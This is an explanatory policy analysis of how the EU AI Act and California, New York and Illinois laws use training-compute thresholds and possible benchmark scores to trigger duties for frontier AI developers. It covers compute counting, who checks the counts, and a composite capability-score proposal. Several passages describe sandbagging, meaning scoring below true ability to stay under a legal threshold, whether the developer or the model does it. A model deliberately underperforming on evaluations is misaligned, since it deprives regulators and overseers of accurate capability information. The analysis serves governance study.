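# Governing the integrity of AI evaluations and thresholds that trigger legal obligations

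## What happens when a measurement becomes a legal trigger?

Governments have begun to regulate the most capable AI models separately from ordinary software. To identify the models these laws cover, legislators in the European Union and three US states all use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The company that trains a model and puts it on the market (the developer, or in EU law the provider) has extra legal duties once the model's training compute passes a fixed value.

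A legal trigger is a measured fact that brings a legal duty into force, and the threshold is the value at which it does so. Triggers are common outside AI. For example, a blood-alcohol reading above a certain level makes driving an offence. Contracts use numbers similarly. Interest payments on loans around the world used to follow LIBOR, a rate based on banks' own estimates of their borrowing costs. Anyone with money or liberty at stake has a reason to dispute such a number, and sometimes to manipulate it.

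A legal trigger for AI could use either training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, or a capability score, which measures what the model can do. Capability scores come from evaluations, a term that covers any structured test of a model. Many evaluations are AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Legislators worry mainly about what models can do, but so far their rules have relied mainly on training compute.

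### From measurement to duty

A measurement triggers a legal duty through a classification, as California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, shows. The statute, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A company that trains a large language model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations is therefore a "frontier developer" and must publish a short transparency report when it releases the model. If the company and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer". It must then also write, publish and follow a safety framework, add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments to the transparency report, and regularly send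 the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its own internal use of the model. It can be fined up to $1 million for each violation.

An error at the start of this chain carries through to the end. A company that counts 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations when the true figure is 1.1 × 10²⁶ will conclude that the obligations don't apply to it, and outsiders may have no occasion to notice, because the transparency report doesn't have to include the count. The trigger can also depend on a forecast, because a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold.

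### Definition, presumption, factor

A law can use a number as a definition, a rebuttable presumption, or one factor among several. This choice determines how much a developer can gain by disputing or manipulating the number.

California's law, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all define frontier models by compute, with the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Compute determines whether a model meets this definition regardless of how capable or dangerous it is, so a dangerous model trained with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations is not a frontier model. A developer that wants to avoid the classification can only dispute the compute count. New York's act does not cover businesses that only use, host or build on other companies' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls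 Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The $500 million revenue test is a definition too, and all three states now share it. New York originally used compute to define "large" developers as well. An amendment replaced that test with California's revenue figure and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Revenue has a practical advantage over compute because companies of that size already keep accounts for tax authorities, lenders and investors, so the figure usually exists, and others have checked it, before an AI regulator needs it.

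| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for most duties; 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Yearly independent audit of large developers | No | No | Yes |

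The EU's AI Act uses compute to establish a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion that the law draws from a fact unless the affected party proves otherwise. The Act has a stricter tier for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models). Their developers must evaluate them (including by adversarial testing), assess and reduce the systemic risks they pose, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and intrusion. A model belongs in this tier if it has "high impact capabilities". The text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, as it stood on 27 July 2026, presumes such capabilities when training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Because compute is only a proxy for capability, the developer may concede the count and still argue that the model lacks the capabilities, under a procedure that a later section describes.

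The presumption applies only to models above 10²⁵ operations. A model below that threshold can still belong in the stricter tier if "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks" show high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate such a model as belonging to that tier, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

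In designation, a number is one factor among several. The Commission has to weigh the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the model's size, training data, training compute, benchmark results and number of business and individual users. Designation is harder to game than a single threshold because lowering one of these figures may not change the outcome. It is also harder to predict, because a company planning a training run can calculate whether it will pass 10²⁶ operations but not how an official will weigh half a dozen considerations a year later.

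The EU and California also differ over who may change the threshold. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the EU's thresholds, and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators, when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary. An early version of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. Lawmakers removed that power, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The state's Department of Technology will instead make annual recommendations to the Legislature, the first due by 1 January 2027. It must consider, among other things, whether people can tell early and simply if the law covers them, and whether parties other than the developer can verify the answer. California's threshold will therefore stay the same, and become outdated, unless the Legislature changes it.

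### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

SB 53 also gives capability measurements a legal role, though indirectly. A large developer's framework must describe how the company defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". It must also describe what precautions follow from the results. The statute doesn't specify a test or a score, but it requires the developer to comply with its published framework. Failure to do so is one of the violations that carry the $1 million penalty.

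A company's safety framework might say that the company will restrict access to a model if it solves more than half of a certain set of virology problems. The company chooses the problems, the threshold and the consequence, but this private policy is still enforceable because California's Attorney General can sue if the model passes the threshold and the company doesn't restrict access.

The weakness is that a precise threshold makes a violation easier for the Attorney General to prove than a promise to act on "significant" capabilities does. The developer can also revise the framework, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may redact passages to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must keep the full version for five years. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, but exempts those that were reasonable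 and made in good faith. The yearly review that must consider outside verification covers only the definitions of the regulated models and companies, not the thresholds inside the frameworks.

Illinois will require large developers to undergo a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a high-level summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

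### The weaker position of capability scores

Training compute is the only numerical trigger based on the model itself that is at all widely in force, and so far it applies only in the EU and California, with New York and Illinois to follow in January. No comparable trigger exists for capability scores. Article 51 of the EU AI Act mentions benchmarks without naming one or setting a passing mark. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, expect benchmarks to be of "fundamental importance" for classifying systemic-risk models. They are predicting how officials will apply the Act, which leaves the importance of benchmarks open.

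The US federal government has come closest to a trigger based on a score. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), orders agencies to build a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency then determines the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The classification depends on test results, with no stated role for compute. But it leads only to a voluntary arrangement, in which a developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

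The White House's voluntary framework for testing AI models may be more binding in practice than on paper. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported in September that the White House had finished the framework in August without publishing it. By mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system, though it was still unclear which models it covered. If that description is right, secret tests with secret scores already affect when American models reach the market, with no statutory basis.

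Three federal proposals would write AI testing into law, but none had been enacted by 4 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act (still a discussion draft) would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before release and SAFE would put government evaluators inside AI companies, while FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards.

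*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Only 22 percent of the provisions it found are in binding law, and outside the EU none of the jurisdictions imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. To decide which countries host a frontier developer, the researchers relied on California's compute threshold and third-party estimates of which companies had crossed it.

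### What integrity consists of

A number that carries legal consequences needs integrity as well as accurate arithmetic. Integrity here means that the measurement is valid for its purpose, its inputs are reported honestly, the people who run it have no stake in the result, and someone can correct it when it is wrong.

These parts can fail separately. An honestly reported compute count loses validity as a measure of danger if a new training method produces the same capabilities with a tenth of the operations. A well-designed test gives a false result if the developer submits a weakened copy of the model. An evaluator who hopes for the developer's next contract has a stake in the result even if every input is sound. The federal cyber benchmark may turn out to be valid, with honest inputs and disinterested evaluators, but its openness to correction is doubtful because agencies share assessments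 with developers "as appropriate" and the executive order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

A measurement involves five roles. The designer writes the method. The administrator controls how the measurement is designed, run and published, and is accountable for it; the administrator and designer are often the same body. The contributor supplies the data. The measured party is the one whose model is measured, and the user is whoever relies on the result, such as a regulator, a court or a customer. For the compute line in SB 53, the Legislature designed the measure, and the developer counts the compute, supplies the records and is the measured party. The developer also designs the capability thresholds in its own framework, so the state and the public rely on a number they had no part in making. Under the federal cyber benchmark, the government is the designer, the administrator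 and the main user.

### Why the incentives reverse

Developers normally want high scores because customers, investors and recruits respond to a leading position. Almost every launch of a new model features benchmark results, and Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on one benchmark, the ARC-AGI reasoning test. The familiar forms of cheating therefore push scores up.

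A legal trigger reverses a developer's usual incentive to seek high scores. If a high score on a test of hacking or virology leads to audits, delays or a refusal of permission to release the model, the developer gains by scoring just below the threshold. Scoring below true ability is called sandbagging, whether the developer arranges it or the model does it. A company might also prefer to report a modest compute figure in its legal filings, even while boasting to investors about the size of a training run. Safety tests, such as those of how reliably a model refuses dangerous requests, are an exception. A high score pleases both customers and regulators, so developers are still tempted to inflate it.

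The strength of this incentive depends on the duties. It is probably weak under the state laws, which mostly require publication and reporting, and a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue. According to Crowell & Moring, only a handful of models had passed 10²⁶ operations by July 2026. OpenAI also endorsed the Illinois bill. The incentive would be stronger under a licensing regime like MONITOR's, because delaying a flagship model by a few weeks could cost far more than any of these fines.

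The reversal also weakens some of the usual defences. Evaluators keep test questions secret to stop developers from inflating scores by training on the answers. Secrecy does much less to stop a developer that wants a low score, because the developer doesn't need to see the questions beforehand to make the model answer incorrectly. However, the company is usually advertising the same model, so a regulator can compare the advertised ability with the ability reported in the legal file. A large gap would call for an explanation, provided that the two tests measure similar things and that the company ran them on the same version of the model.

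## How is training compute counted, and who checks the count?

The EU's 10²⁵ presumption depends on "the cumulative amount of computation used for" a model's training, but Article 51(2) of the AI Act doesn't include a method for calculating that amount. Developers do the counting themselves, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, provide a method. The guidelines show how the Commission will enforce the Act, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret it authoritatively, so a developer could still dispute a counting rule in court.

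### Two ways to count

The hardware method multiplies four numbers: the number of chips, the number of seconds they ran, the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, and utilisation, the share of that peak the chips reached. Suppose a company trains a model on 8,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, for 33 days at 40 percent utilisation. The total is about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold.

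Utilisation is the least certain of the four. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts it at 20 to 60 percent for typical language models. At 45 percent instead of 40, the same chips running for the same 33 days would perform slightly more than 10²⁵ operations.

The architecture method estimates training compute from the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and the number of tokens (the fragments of text on which the developer trains it), so it needs no information about chips. For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. The training software then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Training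 a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and Erben and colleagues count only these active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 100 billion per token would have the same count as the model above. The formula also leaves out some of the computation needed to process long texts, but this usually makes little difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵.

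The two methods differ by more than that. Across 23 models with enough published information, Erben and colleagues found an average difference of about 1.4 times. That gap could put the example model at 9 × 10²⁴ by one method and 1.26 × 10²⁵ by the other. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, which here is about 1.07 × 10²⁵. (In their annex, they recommend the harmonic mean, which is slightly lower.) The Commission lets developers choose any method, so a company near the threshold could try both and report the lower result.

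### What goes into the total

Under the guidelines, a developer should count all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes pre-training, which is the main training run, and later stages such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer trains it on the attempts that score well. The Commission treats everything the developer does to a model after pre-training begins as part of that model's life, so the developer has to keep counting after release.

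The compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training material produced by a model, also counts unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. Public synthetic data is exempt because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. This exemption might also allow a developer to lower its count by publishing a synthetic dataset before training on it.

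A developer may leave out compute for:

- safety tests and other evaluations
- research that helps only by teaching its staff something, including failed experiments
- training a separate "reward model" to grade the main model's answers
- training a larger "teacher" model whose outputs it uses to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation

These choices can decide whether the example model crosses the threshold. Pre-training took 9 × 10²⁴ operations. Suppose the company then uses another 2 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates 100 answers to each problem and the company trains it on the best ten. Generating an answer takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training on it takes about six. If all the answers are the same length, generating them accounts for more than three quarters of the reinforcement learning compute.

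| What the company counts | Total operations | Above 10²⁵? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training only | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Pre-training, and training on the ten best answers | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | No |
| The same, plus writing those ten answers | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | No |
| The same, plus writing the other 90 answers | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

Only the last row follows the Commission's rule. Erben and colleagues would also count these answers in principle, because the answers depend on the model's state during training. But they would let developers skip detailed tracking of activities that together make up less than 20 percent of the total, unless the regulator asks for it. Reinforcement learning makes up 18 percent here, so their exemption could keep this model below the threshold. They would also exclude synthetic data that a developer could reuse for other models, though they acknowledge that recital 111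 of the Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count.

The count also depends on who does the later training. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, a third is 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If a customer did the reinforcement learning for its own purposes, its 2 × 10²⁴ operations would be below that, and the original developer's count would stay at 9 × 10²⁴.

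The guidelines also accept an estimate if, in the developer's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. The example model's full count is 1.1 × 10²⁵, and a reported figure of 8.5 × 10²⁴ would be within 30 percent of it but below the 10²⁵ threshold. The margin doesn't raise the threshold, so a developer that knows it has passed 10²⁵ must still notify the Commission. But a dishonest developer could exploit the margin, because an official would have to show that the company didn't believe its own estimate. The main protection is that developers must document their assumptions and the uncertainty in the result.

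### Who can check the count

A developer should estimate the total before pre-training starts. If it expects to pass 10²⁵, it must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it was calculated. A developer that expects to stay below the threshold must monitor its compute but doesn't have to notify anyone. The Commission therefore doesn't automatically see counts just under the threshold, which are the most likely to be wrong in the developer's favour.

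Erben and colleagues explain that every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation that includes the model's training compute, training time and energy use. The AI Office (the Commission department that supervises these models) can request this documentation. If a developer should have notified the Commission and didn't, the Commission can designate the model as a systemic-risk model and fine the company. The Commission's power to fine began on 2 August 2026.

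The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff that week, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those fall short. Officials also have no agreed technical standard for checking a count. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked Europe's standards bodies to write any standards for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month.

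Erben and colleagues distinguish between developers that declare a training run but understate its size and those that don't declare it at all. For declared runs, the easiest check is to compare the hardware estimate with the architecture estimate, and both with the energy the developer used. This requires no new legal powers, but all the figures come from the developer, so a company that falsified them consistently would pass. The researchers would treat a more than tenfold discrepancy as evidence of non-compliance. That could expose a crude lie about a very large model, but it is far too coarse to settle the example above, where the dispute is about a 20 percent difference.

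Cloud companies could provide more independent evidence. They already record how many chips each customer rents and for how long, which sets an upper limit on the size of a training run. But a developer could split its work between several cloud companies, and some developers belong to the same company as their cloud provider. About 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, and it is unclear whether the AI Act gives officials a right to these records. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could instead voluntarily request the records from their cloud companies as proof of compliance.

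To find undeclared runs, regulators first need to know who has enough chips. They could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, much as banks do under money-laundering rules. They could also map large computing clusters using company announcements, chip sales or satellite images. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second. At 40 percent utilisation, such a cluster would reach 10²⁵ operations in about three days. A map limited to clusters of that size would miss the 8,000 chips in the example, which have less than a tenth of that speed but come close to the threshold in a month.

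Officials could also estimate compute from performance, since a model that does unusually well for its declared compute may have used more. It may instead have a more efficient design, so a surprising score justifies further questions but isn't proof. Employees could report a false count, with protection under the EU's whistleblower directive. They are probably the best hope of catching a careful fraud, because they can see the original records. Chips that log their own activity would provide stronger evidence, but the technology wasn't available when Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025, and it would require cooperation from governments and chipmakers worldwide.

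Someone outside both the company and the European Commission can check much less. Anyone can count the parameters of a model released for download, but they must rely on the developer for the number of training tokens. Some developers publish the chip-hours they used. The Commission estimated one unnamed model at 6.5 × 10²³ operations from its published 370,000 H100-hours, assuming 50 percent utilisation. For most leading closed models, neither figure is public. An outsider can often tell that a model is many times over the threshold, but not whether it is 10 percent above or below.

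### The case for compute as a first filter

The count is imprecise, and training compute is only a stand-in for what legislators worry about. In a 2024 paper, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that regulators should use compute as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then use evaluations to help decide what precautions each model needs. Heim also co-wrote the Joint Research Centre study, so the study is not independent support for that argument.

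The most practical advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before the model exists, while a capability test has to wait until there is something to test. Compute is also expensive, so a compute threshold mostly exempts small companies. It also tracks general ability. Erben and colleagues cite data on 231 language models in which those with larger training runs tended to predict text better. The relationship is much weaker for individual tasks, which is a problem if the concern is a particular ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen.

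Sara Hooker argued in a 2024 critique, to which Erben and colleagues respond, that the relationship between compute and ability is becoming less predictable, with smaller models often outperforming larger ones. Better algorithms and data let developers get the same ability from less compute. For example, models once needed about 34 billion parameters to solve 80 percent of the problems in a standard set of school mathematics questions. Researchers later raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters on the same set from 45 to 68 percent with about 2 percent more training compute.

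Erben and colleagues reply that the threshold should identify the most advanced models at any given time, and doesn't need to track a fixed level of ability. Developers have tended to put their efficiency gains into larger models, so the most advanced ones still use the most compute. The Commission can designate a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous. This is a good defence of using compute to identify the most advanced models, but it is less reassuring about danger. If a model could help with a cyberattack last year, a model with the same ability can help with one this year, even if it took less compute to train and is no longer among the most advanced. Erben and colleagues answer that society may have adapted by then, which will be true of only some dangers.

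Distillation is harder to account for. A company could spend 5 × 10²⁵ operations on a teacher model and use its outputs to train a small student that gains much of its ability. The student's count would include the compute for generating private training data but not for training the teacher, so it could stay well below 10²⁵. Counting the teacher's training in full would overstate the resources behind every small student, and nobody has a reliable way to assign each student a share. One public distillation dataset, for example, drew on 17 models, many of them closed. Excluding the teacher's training is therefore reasonable as accounting, but it means the Commission has to find capable students by other means.

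A third objection is that the training count leaves out computation at run time, which now improves models' performance, for instance by letting them reason at length before answering. Erben and colleagues reply that this happens downstream, after the developer's work is done, and that any such computation during training does count. Their reply is convincing for a customer who runs a model a hundred times and picks the best answer, but less so when the developer sells long reasoning as part of the product, because the developer then controls the extra computation and knows how much it improves the model.

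### Has the threshold changed?

The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the official text of Article 51 as consolidated on 27 July 2026, and the European Commission's website still showed that text in late November. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and has been considering this for more than a year. In July 2025, Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing an internal note, listed the review among the Commission's priorities for 2026. In April 2026, however, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still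 hadn't committed to a change. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a web page for developers, described the threshold as "currently under review".

The number of models above the threshold is uncertain. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) put it at more than 30, citing a second-hand report of figures from the research group Epoch AI. A month earlier, Tech Jack Solutions had given Epoch AI's count as 12 "notable" models. The two figures may cover different sets of models, and neither is a good basis for policy. Forecasts also varied widely. Those by Erben and colleagues for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 models to 2,007.

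They recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶, the figure the American states use, so that officials can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The change would suit a small evaluation unit and fit the Commission's view that "high-impact" means comparable to the most advanced current models. But better algorithms are a reason not to raise the threshold, since they make a given ability available for less compute. A higher threshold would also make the Commission more dependent on designation to catch dangerous models below it, and therefore more dependent on tests of what those models can do.

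## Could a capability score serve as the trigger?

The AI Act already allows a trigger based on a model's capabilities. Under Article 51(1)(a), as published by the European Commission, a model with high-impact capabilities falls into the stricter systemic-risk tier even if it was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations and the Commission has made no decision about it. On that wording, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations could enter the tier as soon as it is capable enough. Its developer would have no reliable way of knowing, because the law doesn't specify a test or a qualifying score.

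The Commission can fill this gap with a delegated act that either supplements the benchmarks in Article 51 or updates the designation criteria in Annex XIII under Article 52(4) (reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman). A passing score attached to Article 51(1)(a) could settle a model's classification by itself, whereas benchmark results in Annex XIII are one of several factors officials weigh. New Annex XIII criteria are unlikely soon because, according to LexisNexis, the Commission's internal plan for 2026 gave the systemic-risk criteria low priority.

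Any passing score would also have to change over time. The Act counts capabilities as high-impact only if they match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Read literally, that covers only the best model and its equals, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, describes a wider group of models from "a handful of companies". Someone therefore has to decide how far below the best model the group extends, and revisit that decision as models improve.

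An unchanged model can drop out of this group because competitors release better ones, even though any danger it poses remains. That fits awkwardly with the Act's preamble. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of systemic risk as well as of a model's generality and capabilities.

### Turning several tests into one score

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) sets out a method for deciding which models have these capabilities. Outside experts wrote it for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, and it is not Commission policy. It leaves open whether the method would be suitable for classifying models under Article 51.

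They begin with a basket of six existing benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, with ten options each
- GPQA-diamond, hard questions that can take a human expert more than 30 minutes
- MATH-level-5, the hardest of five levels in a set of mathematics problems
- HumanEval, short programming tasks
- SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether a model can work as a coding agent (a sample of 50 of its 500 tasks)
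- MLE-Bench, which tests machine-learning engineering (a reduced version)

The researchers want tests that are widely accepted, public, varied and cheap. As a rough guide, a test is too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes a skilled person more than three days. They would also exclude saturated tests, where the three best models all score within one percentage point of the maximum.

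Hobbhahn and colleagues combine the results using principal components analysis, a standard statistical technique. Suppose a regulator gives four tests to 33 models. Models that do well on one test usually do well on the others, so a single number can capture much of the difference between them. The analysis puts the tests on a common scale by subtracting each test's average result and dividing by the spread of its results. It then finds the weights that make the models' combined scores differ as much as possible. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret this combined score, called the first principal component, as general capability.

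In their example, which uses the first four tests, the score captured 69 percent of the variation between models. The remaining 31 percent includes differences that a regulator might care about, such as an unusual talent for programming. The resulting equation is:

Score = 2.60P + 3.27G + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25

Here P is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA-diamond, M on MATH-level-5 and H on HumanEval, each written as a number between 0 and 1. Subtracting 5.25 gives the average model a score of zero. The threshold is the score of a reference model that the regulator considers borderline. For illustration, the researchers chose OpenAI's GPT-4o, as of February 2025.

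| Test | GPT-4o's result | Weight | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.735 | 2.60 | 1.91 |
| GPQA-diamond | 0.439 | 3.27 | 1.44 |
| MATH-level-5 | 0.476 | 2.30 | 1.09 |
| HumanEval | 0.902 | 1.98 | 1.79 |
| Constant | | | −5.25 |
| Score | | | 0.98 |

The score is 0.99 with unrounded weights. Nine of the 33 models reach it, including GPT-4o itself. Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, scores 0.94 and would have reached 0.99 with another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond.

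The statistical method makes little difference here. Once the tests are on a common scale, each contributes between 23 and 26 percent of the total weight, and a plain average of the four results picks out the same nine models. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a simplified version in which the tests count equally or the authority sets the weights. This version would suit a legal threshold better, because a company or a judge could check the sum by hand, and equal weights wouldn't change whenever the regulator added models to its table.

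### The tiered procedure

To save money, the researchers would test models in three steps. A model that scores below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro drops out. The others take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with cut-offs of 40 and 45 percent. Only those that remain take the more expensive tests and receive a combined score. The percentages are illustrative.

A legal text would need tighter drafting. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 36 percent on GPQA-diamond and 45.2 percent on MATH-level-5, and the proposal doesn't make clear whether failing one of these tests is enough to exempt a model. The first step also exempts models on the basis of a single test. It would exempt GPT-4o mini, which scored 63 percent on MMLU-Pro, even though that model beat GPT-4o on both GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5. A developer could therefore avoid classification by deliberately lowering just one score, which is a form of sandbagging.

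Every six months, the regulator would replace saturated tests, reset the threshold and revise the instructions for running the tests. The new threshold should fall between the score of the weakest model that still counts as "most advanced" and the score of the strongest one that doesn't. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect the threshold to rise each time, so some models would leave the stricter tier while people were still using them.

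### How much depends on the choices

The researchers tested how much their ranking changes when the data change. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and falls by 0.02 for every 1 percent of pairs that swap order. Removing any one test gave values between 0.91 and 0.93, so about 4 percent of pairs swapped. Removing two tests gave 0.80 to 0.88. Adding random errors of around five percentage points to the results gave 0.91, and calculating the weights without 20 of the 33 models gave 0.98. The proposal describes the method as robust enough for practical purposes, but its annex describes the same checks as preliminary and says more rigorous ones are needed.

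These are reassuring figures for a league table. A legal threshold depends on something narrower, namely which models end up on each side of the line. Recalculating from the published results shows that this changes a good deal:

| Tests in the basket | Reference model | Models at or above the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All four | GPT-4o | 9 |
| MMLU-Pro and HumanEval | GPT-4o | 6 |
| GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5 | GPT-4o | 13 |
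| All four | o1-preview | 2 |

If the score uses only MMLU-Pro and HumanEval, two Google models and one from Alibaba drop out of the group. If it uses only science and mathematics tests, Mistral Large, GPT-4o mini and Amazon's Nova Pro join. So does Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, because its MATH-level-5 score is listed as an implausible 73 percent. The researchers estimated some missing results, and this may be one of them. A score based on six varied tests should be more stable than one based on two, but whoever chooses the tests still decides which borderline models are included.

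The choice of reference model matters even more. Replacing GPT-4o with o1-preview, another OpenAI model, cuts the group from nine to two. Hobbhahn and colleagues call their choice of GPT-4o arbitrary and say that OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic by July 2025. They leave the decision to the authority, as a matter of law, policy and risk. This is sensible, but it means that the choice a developer would most want to dispute can't be settled mathematically.

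The ranking of newer models also depends on which benchmarks an index includes. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranks first on Epoch AI's general index, with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. In the comparison table in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra ranks fourth on an index from another testing firm, Artificial Analysis.

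The software around a model, often called a harness, can affect its score as much as the model itself. Buntz (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that Astra got that score on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness. It scored 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own harness, which changes two settings. In the Joint Research Centre example, DeepSeek-R1 came 31st of 33 because it kept reaching its response length limit before submitting an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues would therefore have the regulator specify how to run each test, including the number of attempts, and possibly supply the code.

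### How quickly tests wear out

FrontierMath Tier 4 shows how little time a regulator might have before a benchmark saturates. Epoch AI built it from research-level mathematics problems, many of which took a professor or postdoctoral researcher weeks to devise, and suggested that some might resist AI for decades. When the benchmark launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* put the record at 38 percent. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6 percent and solved the last problem that no model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the benchmark saturated.

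Under the rule in the Joint Research Centre proposal, Tier 4 would not yet count as saturated. Three models would have to score within one percentage point of the maximum. Only 41 of Tier 4's problems are unpublished, so each is worth 2.4 points and all three models would need perfect scores. GPQA-diamond would not count as saturated either, since six models in OpenAI's comparison score between 92.6 and 96.0 percent on it. In the researchers' example, the test separated GPT-4o, at 44 percent, from o1-preview, at 72. It is now very little help in telling which leading model is better, so the rule would need to account for the gaps between models as well as their distance from the maximum.

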